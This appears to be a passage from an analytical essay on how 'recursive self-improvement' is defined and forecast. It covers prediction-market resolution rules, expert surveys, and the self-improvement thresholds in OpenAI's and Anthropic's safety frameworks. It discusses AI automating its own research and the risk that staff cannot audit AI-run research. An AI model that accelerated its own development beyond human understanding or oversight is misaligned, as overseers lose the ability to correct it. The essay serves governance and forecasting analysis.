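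These are forecasts of an announcement by OpenAI. If Anthropic automated its research first, the Metaculus question would stay open. OpenAI has a reason to avoid announcing the Critical level, because its framework would then require it to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level*, a market based on the Metaculus question, also depends on what OpenAI reports.

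Manifold's *When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles* requires one system to find and make three successive changes to itself, each raising a benchmark score by at least 5 percent, with no human intervention between them. The system must think of the type of change itself, and someone independent must verify the result. These rules test autonomy well, but they don't test whether the gains compound. A system that gained 20 percent, then 10, then 5, and then stalled would pass. The rules would also exclude a laboratory whose models kept speeding up its research if a person approved each step.

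The Darwin Gödel Machine may have come close to qualifying in 2025, when it raised its score from 20 to 50 percent by editing its own scaffold without human intervention between edits. Whether it qualifies depends on whether a scaffold is part of the "inference pipeline" and whether the separate model that proposed the changes belongs to the same system. A trader could predict the technology correctly and still lose money because of how those terms are interpreted.

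The rules of Manifold's *Software Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* allow people to remain in charge. They require AI to do most of the intellectual work of frontier AI research by the later part of some five-year period, and better software to make AI at least 100 times as capable for a given hardware cost over that period. The second condition takes only about 2.5-fold improvement a year, since 2.5^5 is about 98. Genewein and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency already improves about threefold a year, which gives a factor of 243 in five years.

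The numerical part of this "explosion" is slower than the existing trend. Under the rules, the resolver should look for self-accelerating progress and answer no if the cause is unclear. But the resolver doesn't need every listed kind of evidence, and a steady trend in which AI gradually took over the work could meet both numbered conditions. The market stood at 66 percent in one snapshot, which can't be read as a 66 percent chance of a runaway process.

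Other markets leave even more to judgement. *Major progress will be made on building AI systems* concerned Forbes columnist Rob Toews's prediction for 2025 about AI that can autonomously build better AI. The market's creator promised to follow Toews's decision even if everyone else disagreed, so traders were predicting how Toews would grade his own forecast.

Forecasters can avoid such disputes by choosing a benchmark, but the benchmark may not measure self-improvement. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* used a set of hard programming problems as an indicator of AI's potential to improve itself. The median expert predicted that the best score would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set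 had only 15 problems, so 33 percent meant five correct answers, and that the four leading models had already solved three between them. The experts had badly underestimated progress in programming, but the result is weak evidence about whether AI had begun to speed up its own development.

A better forecasting question specifies an ability that matters for research and a level of performance that anyone can check. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported forecasts of when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups answered the same question, so the differences between their forecasts reflect real disagreement.

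### How loose usage exaggerates progress

The May article in Axios treated AI that helps with research as if it were AI that takes off by itself. Anthropic had reported signs of AI "contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself". The article called this RSI, described it as AI "building itself", and ran under the headline "Intelligence explosion". Anthropic had also promised to publish more about how AI tools had sped up its work, which the article described as a promise to tell the public "when the machine starts building itself".

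Heavy use of AI tools is weak evidence of a coming takeoff because companies would use good tools either way. Suppose a forecaster gives a takeoff a 10 percent chance, and thinks that AI companies would certainly use agents heavily before one but would be 90 percent likely to do so anyway. Learning that they use agents heavily should raise the forecast only to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percent. Evidence that each gain in capability helped research more than the last would justify a much larger change.

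Automation alone doesn't make gains compound, but even people who define their terms can be tempted to infer an intelligence explosion from it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, the web page of a project on governing such systems, defines RSI as a compounding feedback loop. It then says this property is "now emerging in tangible ways" at AI companies, where systems automate more and more of their own development.

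Cunningham and colleagues distinguish being able to automate AI research from actually doing so. They call the research "automatable" when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Companies might still employ people, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly. Even a company that did automate its research might not see its progress accelerate. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that AI becomes able to do the work, which is Clark's figure. Assume also, for illustration, an 80 percent chance that a company then hands the work over to AI and a 50 percent chance that progress then sustains its own acceleration. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 24 percent. A reader who took Clark's 60 percent as the chance of runaway progress would then overestimate that chance by a factor of 2.5.

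Someone who uses the term may not even expect rapid change. *Forecast: Recursively Self-improving AI for 2033*, a discussion forum post, predicts a system that would take about 100 years to double its capacity, and calls this a slow takeoff.

People can also mistake measures of activity for measures of progress. Kahn (2026) opened the news report *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* by saying that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of "research output" for every day its researchers work, but the company's figure was 3.1 days of running time. Agents would raise total output by 31 percent if a day of their running time were worth a tenth of a researcher's day, and by 310 percent if it were worth a full day. OpenAI hasn't published how much a day of running time is worth, and it warned that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such figures.

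Counts of code lead to the same mistake. A forecaster who took Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code as an eightfold rise in progress would expect two years to bring sixteen years' worth of advances. If coding takes 30 percent of the development cycle, as in the earlier example, two years would bring about 2.7 years' worth.

A subtler error is to count AI's help twice. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, it will grow about 6.9-fold in a year. Suppose AI now makes progress 30 percent faster than it would be without AI. A forecaster might speed up the trend by 30 percent and predict 12-fold growth. But AI was already helping during part of the period that produced the trend. If it sped up progress by an average of 15 percent over that period, only the increase from 15 to 30 percent is new. The forecaster should then speed up the trend by a factor of 1.30/1.15, or about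 1.13, which gives about 8.9-fold growth.

If AI's contribution to research has grown steadily while the trend in progress has stayed straight, AI may have offset the growing difficulty of research. Forecasting extra growth from recursion would then assume that research had stopped getting harder. METR's panel largely avoided this problem by comparing future progress with 2018 to 2024, when AI could do little research.

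### How strict usage hides progress

Tools have always helped people build better tools, as the history of compilers and chips shows. It is also a mistake to dismiss today's feedback for that reason, because feedback can be weak or strong. If each gain leads to another a fifth as large, feedback adds 25 percent to whatever people achieve. If each leads to another nine-tenths as large, feedback multiplies their achievements by ten. Both loops consist of tools that help build tools, and neither can sustain itself, but a forecaster who treated them alike would miss most of the progress in the second.

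Helen Toner's comparison of coding agents to compilers is fair as a point about who is in charge, but it would be a poor reason to expect progress to continue at its previous pace.

People can make a similar mistake by assuming that AI isn't speeding up research because it isn't fully autonomous yet. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold in its safety policy for the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. AI could speed up research substantially without crossing that threshold. If it did three-quarters of a junior researcher's work almost instantly, and the person did the rest at the usual speed, the work would go about four times as fast.

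A government that waits to act until research no longer needs humans could also miss an earlier doubling or tripling of the pace of research, and so miss the period when it had the most time to prepare.

### Saying it without the label

The METR researchers stopped using RSI as a technical term and ask instead how strong the feedback is. Other writers can also avoid the term by naming the event they mean. The left column below contains invented examples of loose wording, and the right column shows possible replacements.

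| Loose wording | More exact wording |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models are now improving themselves. | In August 2026 OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays per day of human work. The company has not said how much sooner this will produce its next model. |
| There is a 60 percent chance of RSI by 2028. | Clark gives a 60 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, a frontier model will be able to train a successor without human help. |
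| OpenAI expects RSI in March 2028. | OpenAI hopes to have a system by March 2028 that does AI research under human supervision. |
| Forecasters doubt that RSI will happen. | In August 2025 ten superforecasters gave a median 8 percent chance that two years before 2029 would bring as much growth in effective compute as 2018 to 2024. |

The exact versions are longer and less suited to headlines, but they specify what to look for and when. They also make it harder to use evidence for one event as evidence for another. For example, people cite agents' running time as proof of RSI, but nobody would cite it as proof that effective compute is growing a thousandfold a year.

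### Thresholds in safety frameworks

In AI companies' safety frameworks, these differences in wording affect which rules apply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then meet a stricter security standard.

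The framework describes a model at the Critical level as capable of "recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". Either of two indicators is enough to place a model at this level. The first is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The second is a model that causes an improvement as large as the step from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's earlier models, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Although "fully automated" suggests that people are no longer involved, the first indicator measures only ability and the second only speed, so neither shows whether people are still doing some of the work.

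In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit new laws. That document's table of contents lists risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but none specifically for self-improvement.

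OpenAI estimates a model's capability level partly from tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 78 percent on 41 real bugs from the company's own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. That was below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. Three days later, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. Both statements can be true, since an intern who handles well-defined tasks needn't be as capable as a mid-career engineer. But a reader who saw only the test result would think OpenAI was much further from RSI than a reader who saw only the announcement.

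*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Critical level would come too late. Six months at five times the 2024 speed would bring two and a half years of progress, and the acceleration beforehand would bring the total to about three years. The post also criticises OpenAI for not defining a generational improvement or "several months", and says that self-improvement was the only tracked risk in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside organisation had evaluated. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its requirements, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a similar model without similar safeguards.

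The complaint about timing is convincing for the speed indicator, which OpenAI itself calls a lagging one. But the post dismisses the other indicator too quickly. A superhuman research agent could appear before progress had sped up fivefold, and would then give an earlier warning, but the framework doesn't specify how to recognise one. The post proposes halting development when METR's time horizon, as measured by an independent body, reaches two months. Outsiders could check that more easily, but it would still be a test of ability. A model could pass it at a company that was short of chips and progressing no faster than before.

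Anthropic has moved from testing whether AI can replace researchers towards testing how much it speeds up progress. In March 2025 it separated the ability to fully automate entry-level research from the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers asked whether this meant twice as much progress or twice as much productivity per researcher, and in April Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant twice as much progress.

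Doubling researchers' productivity does much less than double total research effort. In the simplest economic model, if researchers' work accounts for 40 percent of research effort and chips for the rest, doubling their productivity raises total effort by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 1.3. Anthropic's clarification therefore set a much higher bar than some readers might have assumed. It also means the company has to work out how much of any acceleration came from AI and how much from extra chips.

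The consequences of crossing a threshold differ too. At the Critical level, OpenAI would have to stop development until it had specified adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap.

| Threshold | What it tests | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Ability, by comparison with a human assistant | A model that chooses experiments brilliantly but is a mediocre engineer |
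| OpenAI, Critical, first indicator | Ability | A large speedup from many agents that are good but not superhuman |
| OpenAI, Critical, second indicator | Speed | A lasting threefold speedup, or the first months of a fivefold one |
| Anthropic, entry-level research (2025) | Ability to replace people | Researchers who work much faster with agents that can't replace them |
| Anthropic, version 3.1 (2026) | Speed | A laboratory that runs without people at the old pace |

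Suppose AI progressed two and a half times as fast as in the past for two years. If we ignore the different baseline years, that pace would exceed Anthropic's threshold but be only halfway to OpenAI's speed indicator, and the event that METR's panel considered would not have happened. One careful reader could report from these facts that RSI had arrived, another that it had not, and a third that forecasters had been right to doubt it.

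The laboratory in the last row matters because AI-run research can be dangerous even if it gets no faster. If AI ran a company's research at the old pace and nobody understood the results, the staff might be unable to spot a serious fault. A test of speed would miss this danger, while a test of whether humans are still involved would detect it but miss a rapid acceleration that people supervised.

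These definitions would matter even more in law. OpenAI thinks governments should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards RSI, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants the companies' voluntary frameworks to become mandatory. A law that used the term without defining it would let each company choose what to measure, so nobody could compare their reports. One company could comply by reporting how much code AI wrote, another by reporting how often people intervened, and a third by reporting how quickly its models improved.

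### The case for the loose term

A vague warning can still be useful if it comes early. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, Clark says that the best approach is to "socialize the concept" and give people a sense of what is coming. He wanted lawmakers to know about RSI before they began to hear about it in earnest, and a short label serves that purpose better than a technical measure such as an elasticity. Anthropic has also asked how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, in which company leaders, boards and governments would practise their decisions. They would need to practise long before anyone could prove that an explosion was coming.

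The Institute for Security and Technology adds that RSI is unlikely to arrive in a single breakthrough. If it develops gradually, a strict definition may not apply until late in the process, while a loose one draws attention to the early stages. Pachocki wrote that the main challenge is to automate research "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". This is easier to arrange early, while people still do much of the work.

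A commenter on *Sparks of RSI?*, a forum discussion, thought that early signs of RSI can justify precautions, but that most of them don't help anyone forecast what will happen. The commenter compared these precautions to computer security, where people protect a system even against attacks that seem impossible, as long as the protection takes little effort.

Precautions can make sense even when harm is unlikely. If the harm from being unprepared would be fifty times the burden of preparing, it makes sense to prepare whenever the chance of that harm exceeds 2 percent. The superforecasters gave a threefold acceleration an 8 percent chance, which is above that threshold, but acceleration isn't the same as harm. They put the chance of each of four extreme outcomes, such as a disaster on the scale of Covid-19, below 0.5 percent, while the experts' medians were all above 18 percent. The two groups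 would therefore disagree about precautions even if they agreed about acceleration. They could see where they differ if a warning named the harm instead of just referring to RSI.

The loose term can also serve as a warning only once. By the broadest definition, RSI has already begun, so announcing it again would not tell anyone that the feedback has become stronger. If every few months OpenAI published its figures on agents' work, human intervention and the pace of its model development, a change in them could provide a new warning.
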